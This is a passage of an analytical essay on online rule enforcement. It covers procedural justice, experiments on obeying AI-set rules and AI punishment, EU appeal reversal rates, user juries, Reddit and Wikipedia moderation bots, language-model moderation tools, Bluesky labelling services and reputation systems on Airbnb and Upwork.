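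Competition gives users some power, since people who leave take advertising revenue with them. It works best when a rival has different rules and people can see the difference. Steam and itch.io compete, yet both gave way within weeks because they depended on the same payment system. An internal Meta review found that scammers considered Meta's platforms easier to advertise on than Google, but ordinary users couldn't read that review before deciding where to spend their time. The company also learns little from departures about which rule drove people away, and in its figures a person who stays because their friends are there looks the same as one who likes the rules.

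## Whether people accept punishment by a machine

Even a company that can delete any post benefits when users obey its rules willingly, because people who reject a rule look for ways around it. The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied why people obey authorities that can't always watch them. For his survey, interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 to ask about the law, the police and the courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler concluded that people complied more when they saw the authorities as legitimate, or entitled to obedience. Legitimacy depended heavily on procedural justice, which is how fair people think an authority's way of making decisions is, apart from the outcome.

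In Tyler's theory, four things make a procedure seem fair. People want to give their side of the story (voice), and they want the authority to apply its rules consistently and stick to the facts (neutrality), treat people politely (respect), and care about their interests (trustworthy motives).

Software can supply some elements of a fair procedure more easily than others. It can collect a user's side of the story at any hour, and a language model can answer it point by point. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people saw an AI judge as less fair than a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret. Software can also send a courteous notice and apply one threshold to everybody's posts, though that threshold can produce more mistakes in some languages than in others.

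Trustworthy motives are harder to show. A filter has no motives, so users can only judge those of the company that runs it. Anyone who has read that Meta capped the revenue it would give up to fight scams has reason to be suspicious, even if the notice is polite. Human reviewers paid by the company don't solve this problem either.

### Obeying a pointless rule

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people obey a rule less readily when a machine sets it. Participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents, and one disappeared every second. They could press a button at any time and keep the coins that were left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule or gained from it.

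The researchers told 487 of the 977 American participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the other 490 that a fellow user of the recruitment website had chosen it. Both statements had some basis, because ChatGPT chose to impose the rule in 45 of 100 separate chats and 28% of people in an earlier pilot had made the same choice.

Participants followed ChatGPT's rule 64.3% of the time and the person's 63.9%. A further test ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points. Yet participants felt much closer to a fellow user (an average of 5.7 on an 11-point scale) than to ChatGPT (3.9).

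Participants' beliefs about each other made more difference. When asked to suppose that at most a fifth of the other participants disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 44% said they would obey it. That rose to 74% when they supposed that more than four fifths disapproved. The pattern was much the same for the human's rule, and it fits Bicchieri's account of norms. A machine can apparently write a rule that people then expect each other to follow.

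This experiment is good evidence about rules but weak evidence about punishment, because nobody was punished. The stakes were also low, and participants knew that human researchers were running the study. Someone who has just lost an account with ten years of photographs may care more than the participants did about who made the decision.

### Choosing who punishes

Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, did include penalties. They put people in groups of five for 20 rounds. Four members each received 200 points and decided how many to contribute to a shared project, while the fifth acted as judge. Anyone who contributed less than 200 received a penalty, but could choose whether it came from the computer or the judge.

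In one version, the computer and the judge used the same published scale, under which contributing 100 points might bring a penalty of 95. Another version had a mild scale and a severe one, and the computer picked between them at random while the judge could choose. In a third version, violators didn't know the scale.

Violators preferred the computer when they had committed a serious violation and were unsure how severe the penalty would be, perhaps because they expected a person to be angrier with them. They rated human and computer penalties as equally fair, except that a mild penalty seemed fairer when a judge had chosen it over the severe one than when the computer had imposed it by chance. Software that always imposes the standard penalty can't create this kind of goodwill, and programming it to be lenient at random probably wouldn't help.

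*Ruled by robots*, an online experiment on redistributing money, found a similar conflict between what people choose and what they like. Over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but participants viewed the humans' decisions more favourably. Fear of human bias didn't explain the preference for the algorithm. People may also expect machines to be stricter. Respondents in *Perceptions of Justice* (2025) thought penalties from an AI judge would deter people more than identical ones from a human judge. The survey covered two offences, leaving dog mess in the street and lighting fires in dry areas, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of them.

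### Leaving the mistakes to a computer

People may also want a machine to punish others so that they don't have to. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) let groups vote on how to deal with members who kept their money instead of contributing to a shared project. Members could punish each other, or the group could pay a fixed cost for a computer to automatically fine anyone recorded as not contributing. In some versions, the record of a member's choice had a 10% chance of being wrong.

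| Whose information contained errors | Groups that chose the computer |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | About half |
| Only the members' | Over 90% |
| Only the computer's | About 30% |
| Both | About 70% |

In the first three rows, groups unsurprisingly favoured whichever system was better informed. In the last row, the computer was as badly informed as the members, but it was more popular than when nobody made errors. Errors reduced earnings by about 20% when members punished each other and 12% when the computer punished them, but this difference explained only part of the vote.

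The published version, *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2023), attributes the shift to people's reluctance to punish someone personally on unreliable information. That reluctance is easy to understand. If nine in ten members contribute and a tenth of all records are wrong, half of the people recorded as not contributing are innocent, and the computer fines them anyway. A community that hands over enforcement for this reason also gives up the hesitation that protected some innocent people. However, these groups had voted for the computer, which platform users rarely get to do.

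### A bot in the group

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) examined whether a machine's presence weakens a norm among the people around it. They put three people and a bot in each group, and told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally.

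The 236 participants contributed almost the same amount under either label, and the researchers ruled out a difference of more than five tokens. Participants also had similar views of what others expected, and were similarly willing to cooperate with a group member in a later one-off game. The researchers call this "bounded normative equivalence" because they expect it to hold only in settings like this one.

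The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Players saw only the group's total, and it made no clear difference whether the bot contributed everything or nothing, so it isn't surprising that they didn't react to its label either. They also couldn't punish each other. Mutzner and colleagues cite another experiment, by Makovi and others, in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Punishment alone didn't close that gap, but punishment and rewards together did.

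### Explaining a removal

Some evidence comes from real moderation, where users have something to lose. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million posts on Reddit, a collection of forums run by volunteer moderators. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

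That is encouraging for automation, since a program can explain every removal, which volunteers can't do. But the moderators didn't give explanations at random, and may have given them more often to users who seemed willing to learn.

People often learned the forum's norms from the explanations. They would learn very little from a notice that reads only "this post violates our Community Standards." A language model could also write an explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't give the real reason for a removal, for example if a separate classifier made the decision. Such an explanation might satisfy users without helping them avoid another removal.

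### What reversal rates can't tell us

Appeals let users state their case after a decision. In the EU, users can appeal within the platform and then go to one of eleven certified bodies outside the courts. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, explain that these bodies are currently free for users and that the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. They argue that the fees now reward the bodies for handling many cases rather than for handling them well.

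The reversal rates look bad for platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases in which it could review the content (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). User Rights, a body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Users won about 30% of 165 million appeals that platforms handled internally, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

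None of these is an error rate for moderation as a whole, mainly because people are more likely to dispute a decision they think is wrong. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and 5% are mistakes. If 2% of the people it wronged file a dispute but only 0.05% of everyone else does, the dispute body receives 1,000 valid complaints and 475 invalid ones. It will overturn 68% of the decisions it reviews, even though 95% of the platform's decisions were right.

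Reversal rates also depend on the mix of cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March, gives a reversal rate of 35% for account suspensions, 52% for removed content and 63% for content that platforms had left up after a complaint. Almost half of the decisions the centre made after reviewing content were about reported hate speech that had stayed up, and campaign groups had submitted many of these cases. By September, scams had become a large category. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports breaches in 86% of scam cases, which helps explain why the overall reversal rate rose from 59% to 74%. The rise doesn't mean that platforms became worse at moderating, and none of these rates separates decisions by software from decisions by people.

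In the year to March, 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions went to the user by default, with no review of the content, because the platform hadn't supplied it. The 74% figure excludes such defaults, but the 84.4% from User Rights includes them. In cases where User Rights did a substantive legal review, the rate was 72.1%.

Winning may not help much either, because the decisions aren't binding. User Rights found that the final handling of content matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases.

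### Acceptance without responsiveness

Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies. Even if the Centre's decisions were always correct and every platform obeyed them, an unpopular policy would stay in place and be applied more accurately. A fair procedure can make people accept a sanction without making the rule behind it more responsive to what they want.

Experiments suggest that this happens easily. Most participants in the coin experiment obeyed a rule that benefited nobody. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students worked on a task with a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and some not at all. Students who gave their opinion beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who gave it afterwards still thought it fairer than those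 who gave none did.

Human oversight can have the same effect. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought an algorithm was less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared if a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. A company could therefore gain much of the legitimacy of human judgment by hiring someone to approve an algorithm's decisions at the press of a button, as Dutch student grant officials did in the 1980s.

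Procedural justice may not keep automated enforcement tied to human interests. If users think a system is fair, they have less reason to disobey it or campaign against it, and disobedience is one of the ways rules change. The psychologist Robert MacCoun has called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. Enforcement can also respond to public opinion without fair procedures. The English crowds that made rough music gave their victims no hearing, but they changed their targets as opinions changed.

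Fair procedures are still worth having. A person wrongly banned for fraud needs an appeal, regardless of how the appeal affects the rule against fraud. Appeals can also make rules more responsive if the company records users' objections to the rules themselves, not just to how it applied them, and acts on what it learns.

### Juries of users

A more direct remedy is to let users judge each other. In *Digital Juries* (2020), Fan and Zhang had people serve on trial juries for moderation cases. The jurors thought the juries were fairer than platforms' usual procedures, but disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should bind the company.

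People who only hear about a jury seem to think less of it. Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than either juries or algorithms. Whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it, so no procedure is likely to satisfy people who think the rule is wrong.

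From 2011, Riot Games used juries on a large scale in its online game *League of Legends*. Players read the chat logs of players whom others had reported, and voted on whether to punish them. According to Riot, about half of punished players stayed out of trouble for the next three months if they learned only what kind of offence they had committed, compared with 65% if they also received the chat logs and the jury's judgment. But these notices could take two weeks to arrive. Riot closed the system in 2014 and moved to software that responded within about 15 minutes, and it later reported that about 92% of penalised players didn't offend again. Riot may not have counted offences the same way under both systems, but these figures give no evidence that players need a jury to make them behave.

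The better argument for juries of users is that they could soften harsh rules, as English juries did in theft cases. They could do this only if they were allowed to acquit someone who clearly broke the written rule. A company could also ask jurors whether the rule should forbid posts like the one they are judging, and publish their answers.

Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU in half a year. Having five jurors spend a minute on each would take about two million hours of jurors' time, so a company would have to limit juries to appeals or a random sample. Small juries are also erratic when opinion is divided. If 60% of users think a post should stay up, a random jury of five will vote to remove it 32% of the time. With 25 jurors, that falls to about 15%.

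Larger juries don't protect unpopular people, though. If a tenth of users belong to a minority, 59% of five-person juries will have no member from it, and a larger jury will reflect the majority's prejudices more reliably. Expert review or firm limits on what a jury may punish would help, but would make the rules less responsive to the majority.

The company would also choose which cases the jury heard and whether to follow its verdicts. Meta's record with User Rights suggests that a jury's verdicts could have no effect if they aren't binding.

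## Volunteer moderators and central automated systems

In some online communities, users already do most of the enforcing. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each forum, or subreddit. Wikipedia's volunteer editors write the encyclopedia and police each other's changes. Both sites also use plenty of software, but the volunteers control much of it.

| Step | Facebook | A subreddit | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
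| Setting a rule | Meta's staff | Moderators, within Reddit's site-wide rules | Editors, through discussion |
| Detecting a breach | Mostly software | Software, moderators and user reports | Editors and bots |
| Judging it | Software or paid reviewers | Moderators or their software | Editors or bots |
| Imposing a sanction | Meta removes a post or bans a user | Moderators or their software remove a post; moderators ban a user from the subreddit | Editors or bots undo a change; administrators block an account |
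| Revising the rule | Meta's staff | Moderators | Editors, through discussion |

Wikipedia's editors choose their administrators. On Reddit, whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and picks the others. These moderators are users, as Ostrom's design principles recommend, but other users usually can't remove them.

### Norms that differ between forums

A single rulebook works best for norms that nearly everyone shares. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) looked for such norms in 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits over ten months.

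1. They trained a separate classifier for each subreddit to predict which comments its moderators would remove.
2. They ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment, to estimate which other subreddits would have removed it too.
3. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers agreed, then read samples of the comments to work out which norms people had broken.

The study found 8 norms that applied almost everywhere on Reddit, 21 that groups of subreddits shared, and 15 that were specific to individual subreddits. Moderators nearly everywhere removed racist abuse, personal attacks and pornographic links. On r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, moderators also removed personal anecdotes and comments that only said thank you.

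The method may exaggerate how much subreddits agree, because a classifier that has learned to react to swear words will flag an insult in any subreddit. The researchers also couldn't identify the norm behind 32 of the 100 kinds of comment they examined. But norms clearly do vary between subreddits, and some of that variation is a reason to want central rules. For example, hostility to Muslims and immigrants stood out as a breach in only one group, which contained three subreddits.

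### Turning judgement into patterns

Reddit's moderators can automate some removals with a program called AutoModerator. If they keep having to remove racist insults by hand, one of them can write a rule with a condition, such as containing a word from a list, and an action, such as removing the comment or holding it for review. The program then applies the rule to every new comment. With a word list, it checks only for matching text and does not judge whether the comment is racist.

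*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of filter errors. One subreddit's filter for racism removed a comment in which someone jokingly called themselves a "europoor". Another subreddit banned transgender topics, and its filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the string "tren".

Moderators have to find and reverse such mistakes. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 moderators about AutoModerator. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), the program saves time and can spare people from reading distressing posts, but humans still have to correct its mistakes.

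Bots made 44% of the 4.3 million moderation decisions that Alipour and colleagues studied in 24 subreddits. About one decision in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which different moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions. In 93% of the disputed cases where a bot acted first and a human last, the human restored a comment that the bot had removed. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many disputes involved bots (46% and 87%). Its subreddits were mostly political or controversial, so Reddit as a whole may be different.

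After Reddit communities adopted bots, their volunteer moderators did about 20% more policing themselves, particularly of subjective rules, and were more likely to stay on. This is some evidence against the worry that automatic sanctions displace human ones. But pattern-matching bots are bad at enforcing subjective rules, so people still had to do it.

### Posting the rules

Moderators can also prevent breaches by telling newcomers what they expect. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes an experiment with r/science, which had about 13.5 million subscribers. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions in August and September 2016 and placed a notice at the top of a random selection of them. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes the notice, which warned that moderators would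 remove jokes, abuse and medical advice, among other things, and mentioned that r/science had 1,200 moderators.

Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, judging by which comments moderators left up. The notice raised this by about 8 percentage points. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average, so moderators may have had more comments to remove. If 100 newcomers' comments became 170, the number breaking the rules would rise from about 48 to 66.

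The notice told newcomers what the rules were and that many people were ready to enforce them. General reminders may be weaker. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people shown a simulated social media feed, including reminders of what other people do or approve of. None significantly changed how much participants engaged with harmful posts. The participants had no community to join and no moderators to worry about, which could explain the difference.

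### Why newcomers left Wikipedia

Anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and anyone else can undo, or "revert", the change. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined for years. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, blamed the decline on how the community had handled its rapid growth.

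Wikipedia responded partly with software for fighting vandalism. Bots reverted obvious cases on their own. One of them, ClueBot NG, eventually reverted over 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. For less obvious cases, editors could use Huggle, a program that showed them a queue of suspicious changes to approve or revert with one click. Another program, Twinkle, added buttons to the ordinary website.

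To check whether newcomers had simply become worse, the researchers and some volunteers examined the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year, without seeing the dates. The proportion who meant well fell to about 80% by early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. Outcomes for these well-meaning newcomers changed much more.

| Well-meaning newcomers | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a change reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
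| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

In a statistical model of 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those whose edits were reverted had 39% lower odds of staying. The odds were a further 88% lower if the editor who reverted them had used a bot or tool, but this second estimate is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from 3% to 99%. Among 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the second estimate was 49% and more precise, but that group included the vandals the tools were meant to drive away.

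The timing also makes it hard to blame reverts for most of the drop. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers with a reverted change rose by 12.1 percentage points. Even if a quarter of these additional people would have stayed without the revert, and none stayed after it, the proportion still editing would have fallen by only about 3 points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles and unfriendly warnings probably drove away others. Tools accounted for none of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers at the start of 2006 and 40% in 2010, so much of that increase came after the drop. People whose changes were poor may also have been more likely to give up anyway.

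There is better evidence that some tools discouraged conversation. A newcomer who disagrees with a revert customarily raises it on the article's discussion page. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often the experienced editor who made the revert replied.

| How the editor made the revert | Newcomers who got a reply |
|---|---|
| By hand (in 2010) | 56% |
| With Twinkle | 53% |
| With Huggle | 7% |

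On Wikipedia, 918 newcomers tried to discuss a revert with an automated editor, but the major bots couldn't reply. Twinkle's users replied almost as often as people who worked by hand, so people can use software and still discuss their reverts. Huggle's queue encouraged its users to move on to the next case, though people who disliked arguing may also have been more likely to choose Huggle.

Later research supports parts of the account. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated several of the tests on hundreds of smaller wikis, and again found that newcomers whose edits were rejected were more likely to leave and that rules became entrenched over time. Wikipedia also tried to make newcomers feel more welcome. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the Teahouse, where newcomers can get help from experienced editors. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia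 levelled off in about 2014, though editors kept using bots and tools. Those tools may have made the decline worse, but evidently it could stop while they were still in use.

### Volunteers' rules harden too

Wikipedia's rules also became harder to change. In 2005 the community accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new official rules. In 2006 it accepted 24 of 348, and by 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Editors became more likely to revert changes to existing rules, especially when a newer editor had made them. Newer editors had more success with essays, which offer non-binding advice.

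Volunteers wrote Wikipedia's rules and controlled its bots, yet newcomers had less and less influence over the rules those bots enforced. This may be partly because the early rules covered most problems, but it is still a problem for the claim that human enforcement keeps norms responsive.

Reddit's rules have grown too. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) examined archived rules from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. Large subreddits were more likely to adopt new rules, and subreddits moved from lighter to heavier regulation 1,160 times and in the other direction 796 times. The paper calls the trend irreversible, which is hard to reconcile with 41% of the moves going the other way. Older subreddits were slower to adopt some rules and quicker to adopt others. A language model sorted the rules into categories and matched the human coders'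 majority view only 67% of the time, so some of the apparent changes could be sorting errors.

### Unpaid work and petty power

Moderating is unpaid, and many volunteers burn out. Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit's moderators do work worth at least $3.4 million a year, equal to 2.8% of the company's 2019 revenue.

Some moderators also use their position to protect themselves. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found eight kinds of comment that moderators removed almost everywhere, and one was criticism or abuse of moderators. Many of these comments came from users who objected to removals or to the lack of a formal way to appeal. However, the published example is an obscene insult, and the study doesn't show how many of the removed comments were polite.

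Volunteer moderators aren't necessarily more accountable than a company's reviewers. Banned users usually have to appeal to the same moderators who banned them. The moderation records that Alipour and colleagues studied contained an understandable reason for only about 16% of the comments. Unhappy users can start a rival subreddit, which is easier than leaving Reddit, but they have to persuade others to join them.

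### The 2023 protest

Volunteer moderators also depend on the company that hosts their communities. In 2023 Reddit announced high charges for access to its data, which forced several popular independent apps that some moderators relied on to close. In June, moderators of more than 8,000 subreddits protested by closing them to the public, many for two days.

Reddit kept the charges. It warned moderators who refused to reopen their subreddits that it could replace them, and it removed some. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, compared moderators to landed gentry and suggested letting users vote them out. That would have made moderators more accountable, but Huffman was also trying to end a protest against the company. Some moderators had asked members to vote on closing, while others had decided for them. In 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get its permission before making a public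 subreddit private, which made another protest of this kind much harder.

Reddit's moderators, like the soldiers and officials in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, could refuse to do their jobs. They did refuse, but they lost because the company owned the forums and could find other volunteers. Good moderation software would make such refusals even less effective.

The platform that hosts a community can also take over some of its moderators' work. In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits under a stricter policy on hate. In Van Koevering and colleagues' model, the odds that a subreddit would adopt a hate speech rule that another already had were about 73% lower in the period that followed. They suggest that subreddits had less need for such rules once Reddit was enforcing its own. Much else changed in 2020, so the policy may not fully explain the drop. Still, the pattern resembles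 the behavior of the shoppers who stopped punishing a mess once a store employee had done so.

### Language models and local rules

Reddit is introducing Rules Hub, a set of tools that use language models to enforce a subreddit's rules. According to AInauten's *Reddit is introducing a new moderator*, moderators choose which rules the software enforces and what happens when someone breaks one. Unlike AutoModerator, the software is meant to judge posts by a rule's intent. Reddit also wants subreddits to rely less on blocking new accounts, but ZURB objects that these blocks keep out spammers and banned users, even though they also annoy genuine newcomers.

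Language models have done poorly in tests of applying local rules. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits and asked models which rule, if any, each comment broke. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than trivial methods. Models did better on common rules about civility and self-promotion than on rules particular to one community, which a single rulebook also handles badly.

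Alipour and colleagues asked six models whether moderators had ultimately approved or removed a comment. On a scale where random guessing would score about 0.5, the best model scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed. Companies have since released much stronger models than those in either study, and these may do better.

Written rules leave out much of what moderators know. ChatGPT did no better when given a subreddit's rules than when given only its name (*Decoding the Rule Book*, 2025).

 

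Past decisions seem to be more useful. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, which choose from a list of answers instead of writing text. Adding similar cases that people had already decided generally made Jev better at naming the exact rule a post broke, but helped Laya less consistently. Smaller models can also learn from moderators' records. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, trained two kinds of smaller model on data from Reddit and a similar site, Lemmy, and both outperformed existing methods, even in communities that weren't in their training data.

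If accuracy depends on past human decisions, a subreddit that uses a model will still need moderators to make new ones.

Moderators may also have less control over the model than they think. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a model's developer gives it instructions that take priority over those of later users. A moderator's rule therefore ranks below the developer's instructions. Moderators might keep their own instructions to the model secret to make evasion harder. They might also reword a rule because the model keeps misapplying it, and members would then have to follow a rule written partly for the model.

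Neumann and colleagues also worry that moderators will stop discussing difficult cases and lose their knowledge of the community. They offer no data on this, and the records that Alipour and colleagues studied end in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In those records, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days more experience than that colleague, which suggests that disputes gave newer moderators a chance to learn. The increase in human policing after subreddits adopted bots is mildly reassuring, but language models attempt the subjective judgements that those bots left to people.

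A subreddit could send uncertain cases to its moderators, as Facebook sends them to reviewers. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence was useful for this in several tests, while Laya's was less useful. But a model can assign high confidence to a decision about a comment that moderators would argue over. Moderators would also need to review some of these high-confidence decisions to keep those arguments going.

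### Letting users choose

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, gives some of these choices to individual users. Since 2024 anyone has been able to run a service that labels posts or accounts, for example as rude or as spam. Users subscribe to services and decide, for each label, whether to hide the posts, see a warning first or ignore the label. Bluesky also runs its own moderation service, which users of its official app can't turn off, and the company can remove accounts.

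Enforcement is very responsive to subscribers because they can leave a service at once, without a protest or a vote, if it starts labelling harmless jokes as abuse. People who don't subscribe still see the labelled posts, so no single filter hides dissent from everyone.

But hiding a post protects the reader more than the person it attacks. If 30 of a worker's 100 colleagues hide posts that spread a false rumour about the worker, the other 70 can still read it. Whoever posts the rumour may not know that anyone has hidden the posts, and so learns little about what others think of spreading it. Users who choose their own filters may get the feed they want without forming a shared norm.

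Labelling services on Bluesky can also be unfair to the people they label, who may not subscribe and so can't punish a bad service by leaving. Many depend on volunteers, with the same problems of unpaid work and uneven judgement as on Reddit. Threats and scams remain dangerous to anyone who hasn't chosen the right filter, so Bluesky still has to remove some material for everyone.

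## Ratings and scores that add up many people's judgements

Rating systems combine many people's opinions of a driver, a host or a factual claim into one public result, whereas a label on Bluesky affects only what its subscribers see. People still do the judging, but the software's designers decide how much each opinion counts and what happens to someone with a low score.

### Why a stranger's reputation matters

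People often help strangers who can never return the favour. One explanation is indirect reciprocity, in which someone who helps gets help later from others who have heard about it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when indirect reciprocity can last.

Sigmund (2012) describes the simplest version. Two strangers meet once, and chance makes one of them the donor. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. Donors who help get a good image, and donors who refuse get a bad one. If everyone else helps unless they know that the recipient has a bad image, and *q* is the probability of knowing it, helping pays when:

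q > c / b

If helping takes 1 from the donor and gives 5 to the recipient, *q* must exceed 0.2. Someone who always helps gains 5 as a recipient and loses 1 as a donor, for a total of 4. Someone who never helps loses nothing but receives help only from donors who don't know that they never help, so they average 4.5 if *q* is 0.1 and 2.5 if *q* is 0.5.

Gossip keeps *q* high in a village but not in a city. A website that shows every host's rating to every guest can bring *q* close to 1 among people who have never met.

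However, the image in this model records only whether a donor helped. Someone who refuses to help a known cheat therefore looks as bad as the cheat, which discourages people from punishing cheats.

### Retaliation on Airbnb

Guests and hosts on the rental site Airbnb review each other. Before 2014, the site published each review immediately, so whoever wrote second could take revenge for criticism, as Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains. Some people therefore kept quiet or wrote something kinder than they believed.

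In May 2014 Airbnb began an experiment in which it hid some reviews until the guest and host had both written one or 14 days had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, compared these with reviews written under the old system. According to Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings because they could no longer retaliate against a host's criticism. Reviews containing something negative became 12% more common among guests and 17% more common among hosts.

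The change was smaller than these percentages suggest. The share of guests' ratings that were five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. Fear of retaliation therefore explains little of why Airbnb ratings are so high. Fradkin adds in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the researchers found no effect on how well the market worked.

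Ratings also leave out the experiences of people who don't give one. In another experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who hadn't reviewed their host many days after a trip. The coupon raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points, so the guests who hadn't left reviews had apparently been less satisfied. Yet guests and hosts then matched slightly less well. Fradkin's main explanation is that the paid reviews, though more critical, were a poorer guide to quality.

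### When almost everyone gets five stars

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines how clients rated freelancers on a large website, which Holtz and Fradkin identify as Upwork. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Four other online marketplaces showed a similar increase.

To check whether scores had risen only because freelancers improved, Filippas and colleagues compared the star ratings with clients' written comments. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. They estimate that lower standards caused more than half of the rise in scores over six years.

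For ten months the website also asked clients for private feedback, which it did not show to the freelancer or to other clients. These private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. Among clients who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

The website then started publishing averages of the private scores, in batches that made it hard for freelancers to tell who had given which score. The scores began to rise immediately, though clients' written comments changed little. Clients seem to have wanted to avoid harming the freelancer's chances of finding work. Fear of revenge is a poor explanation, since the clients were nearly anonymous.

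This kindness reinforces itself. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating is a serious penalty, so more clients give five, which makes a four even more damaging. Like the English jurors who undervalued stolen goods, these clients softened a penalty they thought too harsh, without anyone changing the official rule.

But lenient ratings make scores less useful. Suppose one freelancer disappoints a fifth of clients and another disappoints a twentieth, and satisfied clients always give five stars. If disappointed clients give two stars, the freelancers average 4.4 and 4.85. If disappointed clients give four, the averages are 4.8 and 4.95, and a newcomer to the site may not realise that 4.8 is comparatively low.

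The website also weighted each rating by the value of the job, so a client who spent $5,000 had as much influence as fifty who spent $100 each.

### Customers' prejudices

When scores are bunched near the top, even a few prejudiced ratings can do a worker serious harm. If one passenger in ten takes two stars off because of a driver's accent, the driver's average drops by 0.2, perhaps from 4.8 to 4.6. Some companies dismiss workers with low ratings. In *Discriminating Tastes* (2016), Rosenblat and colleagues warned that a company acting on its customers' opinions could penalise workers for characteristics that the law forbids it to consider.

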